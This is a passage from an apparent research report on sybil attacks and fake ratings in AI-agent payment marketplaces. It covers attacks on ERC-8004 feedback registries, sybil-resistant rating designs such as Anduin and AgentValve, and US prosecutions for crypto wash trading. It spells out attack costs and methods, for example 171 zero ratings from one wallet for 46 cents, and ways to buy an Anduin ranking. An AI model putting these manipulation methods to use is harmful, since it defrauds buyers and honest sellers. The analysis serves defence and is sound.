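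With the limit in place, it is much easier to damage a well-rated agent than to promote a mediocre one. Near an average of 90, a rating of 0 lowers the average nine times as much as a rating of 100 raises it. Lifting an agent with 1,552 ratings from an average of 80 to 90 would take another 1,552 perfect ratings, while 171 zeros would bring an agent with the same number of ratings down from 99.9 to below 90. A cheat could submit all 171 from one wallet, because the contract lets a wallet rate the same agent repeatedly. One wallet-agent pair on Base had 1,181 records.

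### What a fake rating costs

The median gas fee for one rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. At the Base price, those 171 zeros would cost 46 cents. These figures exclude the small transfer that puts gas money in a new wallet.

Xiong and colleagues compare the price of a rating with what agents earn. Among the Base agents that had received at least one x402 payment the team could trace to them, the median had taken in $0.70, or 259 times the price of a rating. This doesn't show that cheating pays, because the $0.70 is everything the agent had earned, not the extra income a better score would bring. Some of it may also be owners paying themselves, which was common in x402 traffic generally. But agents may have earned more than the team counted, because it left out payments that passed through shared wallets or escrow.

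It is also unknown whether a higher score attracts any customers, a question Xiong and colleagues leave to future work. If customers ignore the scores, fake ratings earn nothing. But even a small gain would cover their cost, since one extra one-cent sale would pay for three ratings on Base.

### Ratings without a purchase

Very little feedback comes with evidence that the reviewer used the agent. Xiong and colleagues read the files linked to the feedback, looking for a proof of payment or a reference to a task. They found neither in 95.4% of the files on Ethereum, 98.7% on Base and 100% on BSC.

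Reviewers might have bought something and not mentioned it, so the team also checked the ledger. Only 6.2% of Base reviewers had ever sent USDC by the method x402 uses, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. Xiong and colleagues call this test generous because a payment to any agent counted, but it would miss clients who paid from one wallet and reviewed from another, paid by ordinary transfer, or used a free service.

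Some feedback was probably meant to record whether an agent responds, not to review its service. Common tags on Ethereum include "liveness" and "reachability", which a monitoring program can test without buying anything. Its reports may be honest and useful, but they don't show whether Grain Watch's wheat prices are right, and averaging them with customers' ratings hides the difference.

### How good is the test for fake reviewers?

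To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues looked up which wallet first sent each reviewer the chain's own currency, such as ether. They then traced that wallet's first funder, and so on, and grouped reviewers whose trails led back to the same wallet, even if the reviewers were on different chains. Finally, they recalculated every agent's score without the grouped reviewers.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
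|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 37.3% | 95.7% | 94.7% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.5% | 72.3% | 89.4% |

An appendix to the paper gives slightly different figures for the last row: 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8%.

The researchers who looked for common funders among NFT traders first removed exchange wallets. Xiong and colleagues removed only funders that were smart contracts, and neither their paper nor its appendices mention removing exchanges. Exchanges usually pay withdrawals from ordinary wallets, so removing contracts wouldn't exclude them. Tracing the funding back several steps makes false matches more likely, because a friend's wallet or a person's own older wallet may also have got its first ether from an exchange.

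Agents can also share a funder for an innocent reason. An agent can pay through x402 without holding any ether, because the facilitator pays the gas, but it normally needs ether to leave a rating. If the platform that runs the agent supplies that ether, its customers' agents will all have the same first funder.

The test may be flagging real customers, judging by the ratings that came with proof of payment. On Base, 92.6% of these ratings came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude from this that the proofs are worthless, since a reviewer can write anything in that field. But they also matched 669 of the 770 proofs to actual payments, and all but one of those payments had gone into the escrow account of the Agent Commerce Protocol, a service that holds a client's money until the job is done. Cheats may have paid through escrow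 to make their reviews look real, or copied the reference numbers of other people's payments. Many of these reviewers may also have been ordinary clients with a common funder.

The test also misses some coordination. In the clearest case in the paper, one operator funded 80 Base wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them never made another transaction. The test excludes wallets first funded by a contract, so it wouldn't have linked these 80.

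The results for BSC rest on very few wallets. Of its 76 reviewers, 45 were in a group, and 20 of those shared one funder and wrote 21,863 of the chain's 29,444 ratings. If the decision about that funder were wrong and those 20 wallets were not flagged, the flagged share of reviewers would fall from 59% to 33%, and the flagged share of ratings from 96% to about 21%. A mistake seems unlikely because the wallets also behaved alike: 73% of their scores were exactly 70, and they wrote 6,295 ratings in their busiest 24 hours.

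But those 20 wallets rated only 312 agents, and removing all flagged reviewers left 3,118 agents on BSC without ratings. The other 25 wallets therefore account for at least 2,806 of those agents, and the paper gives no evidence against these wallets beyond the funding trail. Even if all 25 are innocent, BSC's scores don't look like customers' opinions, because its reviewers averaged 387 ratings each.

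The flagged ratings don't always look like promotion, either. On Ethereum they raised scores by a median of 7 points among agents that also had other ratings. In one group on Ethereum, nine wallets gave three agents 90 ratings, 89% of which were 100. On BSC and Base, however, the flagged ratings lowered scores by medians of 10.3 and 9.0 points. They may have been attacks on competitors, but a simpler explanation is that the ratings used different scales. Base had 2,946 ratings tagged "trade" that were all 0 and 957 tagged "miner-vouch" that were all 1, and a 1 on a yes-or-no scale looks like a very low score out of 100. The size of the effect is uncertain too, since the appendix gives a shift of only 0.2 points for Base.

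### What other counts found

Studies of Ethereum that don't use funding trails also find very little feedback. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum up to 9 April. Only 628 had any feedback, and only 18 of those had feedback from more than one client. One client wrote 645 of the 980 feedback records. A funding test wouldn't flag that client if no other reviewer shared its funder, however many agents it rated.

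Results were similar two months later. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, by OB-David, found that about 95% of Ethereum's agents had no feedback by 9 June, and its figures show that 89% of the rest had a single reviewer. It also found that agents rarely rated each other and that most feedback came from ordinary wallets, and concluded that people still mainly drove the network. That conclusion is shaky because agents also use ordinary wallets, which may not be linked to their registrations.

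Base has far more feedback, most of it about one agent. TrustAgent, which sells risk scores for agents, collected 374,082 records up to 28 July, of which 280,882, or 75%, were about a single agent and came from 62 addresses. By the next day the same addresses had added 3,309 more, about one from each address every 27 minutes. TrustAgent comments that this is not 62 people forming an opinion. The addresses could belong to a network of monitoring programs or to somebody inflating the count.

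The published counts also disagree. If TrustAgent's figures are right, only 93,200 records in July concerned agents other than the busiest one, yet Xiong and colleagues had already counted 122,798 on Base in May. Clients can't erase feedback, so the busiest agent must have had at least 29,598 of the May records, but Xiong and colleagues report only 1,552 for their most-rated agent. For BSC, *The Web4 Agent Economy* collected 11,705 records through a public interface to the registries on 3 August, well under half of the 29,444 that Xiong and colleagues found in May. At least one collection is incomplete or includes duplicates, even though anyone can supposedly check the data.

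TrustAgent's estimate of coordination is also far lower than Xiong and colleagues'. It sampled 150 rated agents on Base, and its own funding filter flagged 8.8% of their 498 ratings. TrustAgent says the results don't conflict because Xiong and colleagues measured the share of all ratings, which a few huge operations dominate, whereas its sample gives each agent an equal chance of selection. But Xiong and colleagues also reported shares of agents, which were just as high, with 96.8% of rated agents on Base having at least one flagged rating. The difference more likely comes from the filters. For example, if TrustAgent looked for shared funders only among the sample's own reviewers, it would have missed wallets that shared a funder only with reviewers of agents outside the sample.

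### Whose job is the filtering?

De Rossi and colleagues acknowledge in their draft standard that fake reviewers could inflate the reputation of fake agents through sybil attacks. They describe the standard's contribution as making feedback public in a common format. "We expect many players to build reputation systems", they write, for instance by rating the reviewers and ignoring the bad ones.

There are good reasons to leave the filtering to others. A filter written into the contract would be public and hard to change, so cheats could study and work around it. Clients also need different things, since somebody paying one cent for a wheat price can accept more risk than somebody buying a medical opinion. And if the filter wrongly excluded honest reviewers, as a funding test might, they would have no alternative. In the public discussion of the proposal by De Rossi and colleagues, one developer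 called keeping enforcement out of the standard a correct design choice.

Some outside services now filter ratings. An explorer run by QuickNode (2026), which provides access to blockchains, calculates scores only from unrevoked ratings between 0 and 100 whose tags are on an approved list. This excludes the rating of −155,000 but not the 171 zeros. TrustAgent gives each group of reviewers with a common funder one vote, so 200 wallets funded by one person count once. But unless it first removes exchanges, thousands of unrelated customers who funded their wallets from the same exchange will also count once. The two services may give clients different answers about the same agent, and an agent that reads the registry directly gets unfiltered ratings.

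Xiong and colleagues think the standard should do more by default. A common test would check whether an agent is working, so that search tools can hide empty registrations. The contract would enforce a fixed unit and range for each tag. It would report a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme ratings, instead of the average, and it would limit how much any one reviewer counts. Each rating would refer to a real payment or task, or the summary would at least show how many do. Reviewers might have to put up a deposit, which they would lose if someone successfully disputed the rating. The contract would also cap the combined influence of reviewers who share a funder, and the ban on self-review would cover wallets linked by funding to the owner.

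The team hasn't built or tested any of this. Fixed scales would stop the one-rating attack and make averages meaningful, without obviously harming anyone. Using the median would help less than it seems to, because it resists false ratings only while they are a minority, and two fake reviewers outnumber one honest one. Requiring a payment would end free reviews, but the owner of Grain Watch could use a spare wallet to buy a price from Grain Watch for one cent, get the cent back and attach the genuine receipt to a review. The funding rules would catch an owner who funded that wallet directly, but not one who funded it from an exchange, unless the rules treated everyone who used that exchange as a single reviewer.

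## Can ratings be built that fake identities cannot cheaply move?

A rating can resist fake identities if it counts only transactions that cost a cheat real money. In a test of Anduin, a rating of this kind for x402 sellers, a cheat had to spend $8,259 to rank first for all 813 buyers, about 23 times the $358 needed under an ordinary recommendation method. But ranking first for the largest of those buyers cost only $291, and a payment from a cheated customer raises a seller's rating as much as one from a satisfied customer.

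### Why a single public score fails

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation score is safe from fake identities (sybils). A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of dealings, not on who the parties are. Average review scores and customer counts are both symmetric.

Suppose a website ranks sellers by a formula based on who has paid whom, and Grain Watch, the wheat-price agent, comes first. A cheat creates a new wallet for every wallet in the market and repeats every payment among the copies. The copied Grain Watch has the same position among the copies as the real one has among the originals, so a symmetric formula must give both the same score. The cheat can do this without knowing the formula. On a real ledger each copied payment costs a fee, but a cheat would normally copy only the part that the formula rewards,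 such as a few good reviews.

Each buyer can avoid this problem by calculating its own ratings, starting from the parties it has already dealt with. A cheat then gains nothing by copying the market with fake identities, because no dealings connect the buyer to the copy. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which such ratings, based on paths or flows through the network of dealings, resist fake identities. The drawback is that Grain Watch no longer has one rating that everyone can look up.

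### An early version for eBay

In *Bazaar* (2011), Post, Shah and Mislove applied this idea to eBay. Their system is unrelated to Coinbase's catalogue of the same name. They cite a user who opened 260 accounts, faked positive feedback and stole over $717,000 from more than 5,000 people.

In one system, every successful sale creates a link between buyer and seller, worth the price paid. Before a new purchase, the marketplace calculates the maximum flow between the two parties, which is the most money that could pass from buyer to seller through all the links together if each link could carry no more than it is worth. If the maximum flow is less than the price, the marketplace flags the purchase as risky.

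Suppose a buyer has $2 of past trade with Ben and $15 with Carol, and Ben and Carol each have $10 of past trade with the same seller. At most $2 can flow through Ben and $10 through Carol, so the maximum flow is $12. The marketplace would allow a $10 purchase and flag a $15 one. While the buyer waits for the goods from a $10 purchase, the marketplace puts $10 of the links' value on hold, so the seller can't use the same trust to take money from other people. If the buyer then leaves positive feedback, the marketplace releases the $10 and adds a direct $10 link between buyer and seller, but if the feedback is negative, it removes the $10 permanently.

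Suppose a cheat's 500 accounts have recorded thousands of dollars of sales to each other but only one genuine sale, for $5. Any flow from an honest buyer still has to pass through the $5 link, so the cheat can steal at most $5 in total, whichever account does the selling. Post and colleagues limit what the owner can gain from fake accounts rather than trying to identify them. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) calls this approach sybil tolerance.

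Post and colleagues tested the system on 90 days of feedback from eBay's UK site, covering about 8.9 million purchases in five categories. The system wrongly flagged 1.1% to 4.7% of good sales, depending on the category. They simulated only users with at least five transactions in that period, so occasional users would probably fare worse. They estimated that the system would have flagged 36% of the sales that ended in negative feedback, measured by value. Some of the other 64% may have been honest sales that went wrong.

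Fraud can still be profitable under the limit, because a seller who does £1,000 of honest business keeps the profit from it and can then steal up to £1,000. But the limit is a big improvement on a market where 260 free accounts are enough.

### How Anduin rates a seller

The eBay system depends on honest feedback, which is scarce among agents. Anduin, which Ramji and colleagues published in November 2026, uses only payments already on the ledger to rank sellers that a buyer hasn't tried yet.

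The payments form a network that links each buyer to every seller it has paid. In the basic version, each link's weight is the total amount the buyer paid the seller in the past 90 days. To rate a seller that is new to a buyer, Anduin looks for three-step routes between them. Each route goes from the buyer to a seller it already uses, then to another customer of that seller, and then to the new seller, which that customer has also paid.

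Suppose a bakery's agent has paid Grain Watch $4 and is considering a weather service called Rain Watch. A mill has paid Grain Watch and Rain Watch $8 each, and a farm has paid them $1 each. Ramji and colleagues propose three ways to turn these amounts into a rating.

Plain flow is the maximum flow from the bakery to Rain Watch. The mill's route could carry $8 at its far end and the farm's $1, but all flow must first pass through the bakery's $4 link to Grain Watch, so the rating is 4. A rating can never exceed what the buyer has spent with the sellers it already uses. This limit makes plain flow cautious but also produces many ties, since any other seller with a large enough customer would score 4 too.

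Summed flow treats each of the other customers separately. The mill contributes the smallest amount on its route, which is the bakery's $4. The farm contributes $1, so the rating is 5. The farm's use of Rain Watch now adds to the rating, which it didn't under plain flow.

Amplified flow lets the customers share capacity. Two of Grain Watch's other customers have paid Rain Watch, so Anduin doubles the bakery's link from $4 to $8 before calculating the maximum flow. The mill and the farm could carry $9 between them, but the doubled link can carry only $8, so the rating is 8. Under summed flow, the farm had room for $4 but used only $1. Amplified flow lets the mill use the remaining $3.

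### Why a fake rating costs real money

Suppose a cheat sets up a worthless weather service called Storm Watch, and 100 of the cheat's wallets pay it $1,000 each, reusing the same money. These payments don't affect the bakery's ratings, because no route connects the bakery to Storm Watch.

To create a route, the cheat has to pay Grain Watch from at least one wallet. Every route passes from Grain Watch to one of the cheat's wallets, and that step can carry only as much as the wallet has paid Grain Watch. If the wallets have paid Grain Watch a total of $8, Storm Watch's rating can't exceed 8. The cheat can't get the $8 back, because Grain Watch is an honest business and keeps it.

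The same limit applies to all three ratings. Amplified flow widens the bakery's link but never the links between Grain Watch and its other customers. In summed flow, no customer contributes more than it has paid to sellers that the bakery uses. Extra wallets can help a cheat reach the limit. One wallet that pays Grain Watch $8 earns a summed rating of only 4, because the bakery's link is $4, while two wallets that pay $4 each earn 8. But ten thousand wallets that pay a total of $8 can't earn more than 8.

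Christiano (2016) observes in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* that many reputation systems are safe only because their operators keep the algorithm secret, avoid high-stakes uses or have other information about who is cheating. Anduin's limit holds even if a cheater knows the formula.

### The test on 813 buyers

Ramji and colleagues calculated ratings from the 24.4 million payments made in the 90 days before 21 June 2026, then checked which new seller each buyer paid first in the next 30 days. They could use just 813 of the 136,646 buyers, because only 3,656 paid anyone again in that time and most of those didn't try a new seller that already had at least two customers. The average buyer had 381 candidate sellers.

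They also calculated the minimum a cheat would have to spend to put one fake seller first, or in the top five, on every buyer's list. For comparison, they used collaborative filtering, a standard method that counts how many customers of the buyer's existing sellers have also paid the new seller.

| Rating | Buyers whose next seller came first | Cost of first place | Cost of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
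| Number of payments received | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $138 |
| Plain flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $2,420 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $1,420 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 |

Amplified flow and collaborative filtering were about equally accurate, since the gap between 22.8% and 23.2% is about three buyers. Anduin's advantage is therefore that it costs cheats more to manipulate. The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the 90 days. Counting payments was expensive to manipulate at the very top, where a cheat would have had to pay for 12.8 million transactions, but it predicted badly. Plain flow also predicted badly, because it left sellers tied for 78% of buyers.

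Ramji and colleagues got their headline accuracy of 23.6% with a different version of amplified flow, which uses the logarithm of the amount each buyer has paid. They didn't calculate the cost of attacking that version, which is probably lower. A link of v dollars counts as log(1 + v), so seven wallets that have each spent $1 count for slightly more than one customer who has spent $100. A cheat can split money among wallets for a few fees, so large honest customers would offer much less protection.

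Another version counts the days on which a buyer paid a seller. It was the most accurate, at 25.5%, and a cheat would have to wait as well as pay to build up a score. Ramji and colleagues left it out of the cost comparison because they could not put a dollar price on the waiting.

### Where the protection runs out

The largest buyer had spent $12,612 in the 90 days, nearly a third of the total for all 813 buyers. A cheat could rank first for this buyer by spending $291, about two days' worth of the buyer's spending. The price is low because it depends on how well the other candidates score, not on how much the buyer spends. The same position cost $1.86 under collaborative filtering, so Anduin is a large improvement, but $291 is still a modest sum if a cheat can win even a small part of that buyer's business.

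These prices are for one fake seller, and a cheat could promote several for little more. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that maximum flow stops any one fake identity from scoring higher than its creator but doesn't limit the total score of all the fakes. Anduin calculates each seller's rating separately. Once the cheat's wallets have paid Grain Watch, they can also pay ten fake weather services, and each gets the full benefit of that first spending. The extra payments cost only fees, because the cheat receives the money. A cheat who has bought first place could therefore also fill much of the first page.

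The $8,259 may also be too high. The tested version counts each payment as its price plus a 1.7-cent transaction fee, the average across the chains in the data, and the estimate is based on the cheat paying both. In x402, the facilitator usually pays the fee. If a cheat made one-cent purchases and the facilitator paid the fees, each purchase would add 2.7 cents to the rating for one cent of spending, and first place with all the buyers could cost as little as $3,100. The cheat would also receive the data or services it bought.

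Two assumptions behind the limit are harder to rely on. Ramji and colleagues assume that the cheat controls none of the sellers the buyer already uses. If Grain Watch's owner launched Storm Watch, the owner's wallets could pay Grain Watch any amount and get it back. Plain flow would still cap Storm Watch at the bakery's $4, but summed and amplified flow would have no cap.

They also assume that no honest buyer has paid the fake seller, reasoning that such a payment would reflect genuine service. But honest buyers also pay when they are defrauded. If Storm Watch sells the mill $8 of invented forecasts, the mill's payments raise Storm Watch's rating with the bakery just as payments for good forecasts would, and Storm Watch earns $8 instead of spending it. The mill can't lower the rating by complaining, because Anduin doesn't use feedback. It can only stop buying, and its past payments will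 count until they are 90 days old.

For the same reason, the accuracy figures measure how well Anduin predicts what buyers do next, not whether they choose well. Some of these buyers may not be real customers. Ramji and colleagues removed only payments from a wallet to itself, but Ling and colleagues found that most x402 payments on Base moved within linked groups of wallets. If one operator runs 50 wallets that try the same sellers in the same order, each wallet's next purchase is easy to predict from the others. Nobody has checked how many of the 813 were like this.

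A new buyer sees no ratings because it has made no payments for a route to start from. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers begin with a list of approved sellers, after which a single payment is enough to produce some ratings. A new seller has no rating until another customer of the buyer's existing sellers pays it. An honest newcomer could speed this up as a cheat does, by spending money at popular sellers from its own wallets, but it would in effect be paying its competitors for advertising.

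### Limiting the money at risk

A buyer could limit how much it might lose to sellers instead of ranking them. *AgentValve*, a design from October 2026, does this with a smart contract that adapts the holds and feedback of the eBay system. Agents extend trust to each other in dollar amounts. The contract lets a payment through only if the trust along the routes from buyer to seller adds up to the price. It then holds that trust until the buyer leaves feedback or a deadline passes, and releases it if the buyer leaves no feedback.

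The first trust comes from agents called TrustRoots, which the system's founders choose and everyone has to assume are honest. A new seller can get its first trust by paying a nonrefundable fee. A $5 fee buys $5 of trust in total, even if the seller splits it among 50 identities.

Suppose honest agents have extended $20 of trust in total to a cheat's identities. They can have at most $20 at risk with the cheat at any one time, because a payment to any identity uses up part of the same $20. Anduin lacks this shared limit. In simulations with up to 10,000 fake identities, the money at risk stayed within the limit, while under two simpler policies based on public feedback it grew in proportion to the number of identities.

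But the limit applies at any one moment, not to the total over time. Suppose a cheat pays $5 to join and sells 500 invented wheat prices for a cent each. If the buyers complain, the cheat loses the trust and has only earned back the fee. If they don't notice, the contract releases the trust at the deadline and the cheat can sell another 500. Buyers who believe the prices may also leave positive feedback, which raises the limit. *AgentValve* suggests different deadlines for different services, but a longer deadline also ties up honest sellers' trust for longer.

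Dishonest buyers are a problem too, because a false complaint destroys trust along the whole route. If routes can have up to ten links, each dollar that a malicious buyer has paid to honest agents can destroy at most nine dollars of trust between them. The cost to the attacker could be lower, since a refund doesn't cancel the trust that the original payment created. A malicious buyer can also repeatedly make a purchase and withhold feedback until the deadline, which keeps other people from using the trust. *AgentValve* leaves this problem to future work.

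The system may also refuse many honest payments while the market is small. In a test on a network of 1,055 accounts built from Ethereum transactions, it admitted only half of 100 payments between randomly chosen pairs, even with the most generous settings tested. In 44% of cases, no route between the two parties had enough trust. Real refusals would probably be rarer, because the test payments were worth up to about $12 and one-cent purchases need much less trust. Also, 87% of the transfers in the underlying data were between parties that had already dealt with each other, and a buyer with enough direct trust in a seller doesn't need a longer route.

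### What each defence adds to a one-cent payment

AgentValve's simplest payment, over one direct link, uses about three times as much gas as an ordinary token transfer. On Ethereum, that payment costs between 4 and 21 cents, and leaving positive feedback costs another 1.5 to 7.5 cents. Leaving a rating on Base costs about a twentieth as much as on Ethereum. If the same ratio applied to AgentValve, its payment on Base would cost between 0.2 and 1 cent, which is still a lot to add to a one-cent purchase.

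Ramji and colleagues also consider paid evaluation, in which an escrow contract holds the money until a third party approves the work. They give $1 as an example of a minimum, a hundred times the median x402 payment. Escrow minimums were also a problem for online marketplaces years ago. Post and colleagues report that the escrow service eBay recommended charged at least $22, so it made sense only for expensive goods.

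Curation, where somebody vets each seller before listing it, costs a fixed amount per seller. In Ramji and colleagues' data, 50,390 sellers received an average of about 1,300 payments each over 157 days. Spread over that many payments, a $50 review would add nearly 4 cents to each. The figure would be higher for most sellers, because a few very busy ones pull the average up.

A deposit that the seller forfeits for cheating is much cheaper per payment. At 5% interest, locking up $100 for 157 days costs the average seller about $2.15, or less than a fifth of a cent per payment. The expensive part is settling buyers' complaints over one cent.

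Identity credentials, including proof of personhood, cost almost nothing per payment once issued, but they don't show whether a seller's service is good.

| Defence | Added to a one-cent payment | What a cheat can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Anduin | Nothing on the ledger | Buy a rating by spending at the victim's usual sellers |
| AgentValve | 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, before feedback | Repeat frauds that buyers don't report |
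| Paid evaluation | As much as $1 | Mislead or bribe the evaluator |
| Curation | Nearly 4 cents if a review costs $50 | Turn dishonest after approval |
| Deposit | Under 0.2 cents for $100 | Cheat on sums too small to dispute |
| Credentials | Almost nothing | Sell bad services under a real name |

Combining a deposit with occasional evaluation could avoid most of the cost. If an evaluator charges $1 to check one randomly chosen sale in every 1,000, evaluation adds a tenth of a cent to each payment. Suppose the seller loses a $100 deposit if the sale fails the check. A seller who cheats on 1% of its sales then gains at most 10 cents per 1,000 sales, but has a 1% chance of losing the deposit, an expected loss of $1. The deposit must stay locked until the check is over, and the seller must not know which sale the evaluator will check. The evaluator must also be accurate, because if it wrongly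 failed one honest sale in 100, an honest seller would also lose an average of $1 per 1,000 sales, out of an income of $10.

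## What happened to crypto fraudsters who were caught, and who would answer for an AI agent?

Most crypto fraudsters who got caught lost a listing, a reward or an account, and could carry on with a new wallet. In the best-known US cases, authorities pursued about 40 people and firms, mainly for selling wash trading as a service or running off with buyers' money. The strongest evidence in the wash trading cases came from recorded sales calls and company records, which showed who was behind the wallets and what they intended. An AI agent can't pay a fine or go to prison, so whoever runs it would probably have to answer for it, as Coinbase did in 2021 after two of its trading programs traded with each other.

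### What a marketplace can take away

A marketplace can punish only the account it sees. If OpenSea delists the Harbour Cats copies, the stranger keeps the minting fees and can sell the copies on another site. If an airdrop project disqualifies the student's 300 wallets, as LayerZero did with wallets it judged to be sybils, the student loses the tokens and the money spent on gas but can farm the next airdrop with 300 new wallets. OpenClaw banned the accounts behind the harmful skills that Unit 42 reported, but when the attacks on its registry began, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there.

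Bans hurt most when the account is valuable. An artist with a verified badge and five years of sales loses a lot if a site closes her account, while a cheat with a ten-minute-old wallet loses almost nothing. A mistaken ban can therefore punish an honest seller more than a correct ban punishes a cheat. OpenSea's short-lived cap on free minting had a similar fault.

Courts can punish the person behind a fraud, who can't be swapped for a new one, but that person can start another project before being arrested. The IRS's *Two defendants charged In non-fungible token (NFT) fraud and money laundering scheme* (2022) describes two men who allegedly abandoned an NFT collection called Frosties within hours of selling out, shut its website and moved about $1.1 million to their own wallets. Within three months they were advertising a second collection, Embers, which investigators expected to bring in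 $1.5 million.

### The FBI's own token

The FBI set up a fake crypto company, NexFundAI, to catch people who sold wash trading. The company had a website and an Ethereum token that people could trade on Uniswap, an exchange run by smart contracts. People posing as the token's promoters then discussed it with market makers, which offered to trade the token with themselves.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Eighteen Individuals and Entities Charged in International Operation Targeting Widespread Fraud* announced the results in October 2024. Prosecutors in Boston had charged 15 people and three firms, seized more than $25 million and deactivated bots that wash traded about 60 cryptocurrencies. Some defendants had nothing to do with the FBI's token, including the leaders of Saitama, a token company with a peak market value of $7.5 billion, who allegedly hired market makers to fake its trading.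 Two people left Saitama to create their own tokens, and wash trades allegedly inflated the volume of both.

Gotbit, the best-known of the market makers, lost the most. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm "Gotbit" and Founder Sentenced for Market Manipulation*, in June 2025 a judge ordered the firm to forfeit about $23 million and stop operating during a five-year probation. Its founder, Aleksei Andriunin, was sentenced to eight months in prison, almost exactly the time since his arrest. The founder of another market maker, MyTrade, had already pleaded guilty.

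CLS Global, a market maker registered in the United Arab Emirates, paid far less. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm Sentenced for Cryptocurrency "Wash Trading"* gives its penalty as $428,059, including seized cryptocurrency, and a three-year ban from US crypto markets. The firm had more than 50 employees, all outside the United States. The ban leaves it free to serve customers elsewhere, and the announcement includes no measure to stop its staff from opening a new firm.

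Prosecutors in California used the same method with several more FBI tokens. The IRS's *Ten foreign nationals charged in an international operation targeting cryptocurrency market manipulation* (2026) names ten executives and employees of four firms, including three more people from Gotbit. Courts had sentenced two of the ten by the end of March 2026. A third had a "relatively minor" role, so in May a judge sentenced him to time already served and ordered him to return to India, according to *Crypto 'Wash Trading' Co. Employee Ordered To Self-Deport* (Eslinger, 2026).

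Extradition has been slow. British police arrested Saitama's former chief executive, Manpreet Kohli, in October 2024. Whale Alert's *Former Saitama CEO Faces U.S. Extradition* (2026) reported in August that a British judge had rejected his attempt to stay in the country, but that he was on bail and could still appeal.

Taking back the profits isn't enough to deter wash trading unless detection is nearly certain. Suppose a firm earns $1 million from fake volume and must return it all if prosecutors catch it. It still gains on average unless they catch it every time. If it must also pay a $4 million fine, it breaks even on average when they catch it just one time in five. Gotbit had received tens of millions of dollars from clients, so the $23 million may have been less than its income.

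### What the recordings showed

The studies of NFT wash trading had to infer from circular trades and shared funding sources that one person controlled several wallets. In the NexFundAI case, a CLS Global employee said on a video call that the firm's algorithm "basically does self-trades", using multiple wallets "so it's not visible", and added, "I know that it's wash trading". These statements establish who controlled the wallets and that they meant to deceive, which no pattern of transfers can prove.

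The market makers also explained why their clients wanted fake trades. MyTrade's founder said that enough volume could persuade an exchange to waive its listing fee. Gotbit's founder described wash trading in a 2019 interview as a way to get tokens listed on CoinMarketCap, a popular price-tracking website. An analyst with only the ledger would have had to guess at these motives.

The firms' own records may be the closest thing to ground truth outside Mt. Gox. Gotbit allegedly kept spreadsheets that compared "Created Volume" from wash trades with "Market Volume" from everyone else, and CLS Global's dashboard separated volume in a similar way. If researchers could match these records to the ledger, they could test whether a detector catches the wash trades and how often it flags outsiders' trades. The outsiders' trades might not all be genuine, because a client might have hired a second market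 maker.

Undercover work reaches only people who deal with strangers, so it would miss Tom, who trades an NFT between his own wallets and doesn't seek clients. A sting also finds firms careless enough to explain the fraud on video, so the recordings probably overstate how openly wash traders talk about it. Ledger analysis played a part, since the blockchain-monitoring company TRM Labs says it supported the investigation, but the charges describe conversations and documents in far more detail than wallet patterns.

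### NFT sellers and an OpenSea manager

The NFT prosecutions mostly concern rug pulls, in which the sellers of a project collect buyers' money and abandon it. In the largest case, prosecutors accused Gabriel Hay and Gavin Mayo of taking more than $22 million through a series of projects between 2021 and 2024 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Two California Men Charged in Largest NFT Scheme Prosecuted to Date*). MLex's *California man pleads guilty to role in NFT rug pull scheme* (2025) reported Hay's guilty plea in July 2025.

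Two other cases involve collections whose names recall the Bored Ape and Mutant Ape Yacht Clubs, among the most valuable NFT projects. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Nonfungible Token (NFT) Developer Pleads Guilty to an International Scheme* reports that the developer of Mutant Ape Planet admitted conspiring to defraud buyers. The department's *Three United Kingdom Nationals Charged In Connection With "Evolved Apes" NFT Scam* announces fraud and money laundering charges against three men. The charges in both cases were about defrauding buyers, so they don't show that copying a name or style alone would have led to prosecution.

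Investigators identified the Frosties sellers partly through their Coinbase accounts, which were linked to a government ID and a bank card. A fraudster who never cashed out through such an exchange would have been harder to find.

Prosecutors in the OpenSea case knew who had made the trades and won at trial, but they ultimately lost the case. Nathaniel Chastain, a product manager, knew in advance which collections OpenSea would feature on its homepage. In 2021 he secretly bought NFTs from them through anonymous wallets and resold them, making about $57,000 from at least 15 trades (Invezz, 2026). A jury convicted him of wire fraud and money laundering in 2023.

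An appeals court overturned Chastain's conviction on 31 July 2025. Wire fraud requires a scheme to take money or property, but the trial judge had allowed jurors to convict even if the homepage information had no commercial value to OpenSea, as Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Vacates NFT "Insider Trading" Conviction in United States v. Chastain* (2025) explains. *US appeals court overturns ex-OpenSea product manager's NFT insider trading conviction* (Stempel, 2025) says jurors were free to convict Chastain for acting unethically. In January 2026 prosecutors decided against a retrial and agreed to drop the case after a one-month deferral. Chastain had already served his sentence, and he agreed not to contest the forfeiture of his profits.

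### How many cases, and how much fraud

The cases above cover a tiny part of the suspected fraud, and some kinds don't appear in them at all:

| Suspected fraud | One measure of its scale | Charged in the US cases above |
|---|---|---|
| Wash trading of NFTs | 12,413 cases on Ethereum to January 2022 | Nobody |
| Imitation NFT collections | 8,019 collections | Four people, for defrauding buyers |
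| Sybil wallets in airdrops | About 100,000 wallets confessed to LayerZero | Nobody |
| Wash trading of other tokens | At least $2.6 billion | 24 people and three firms |

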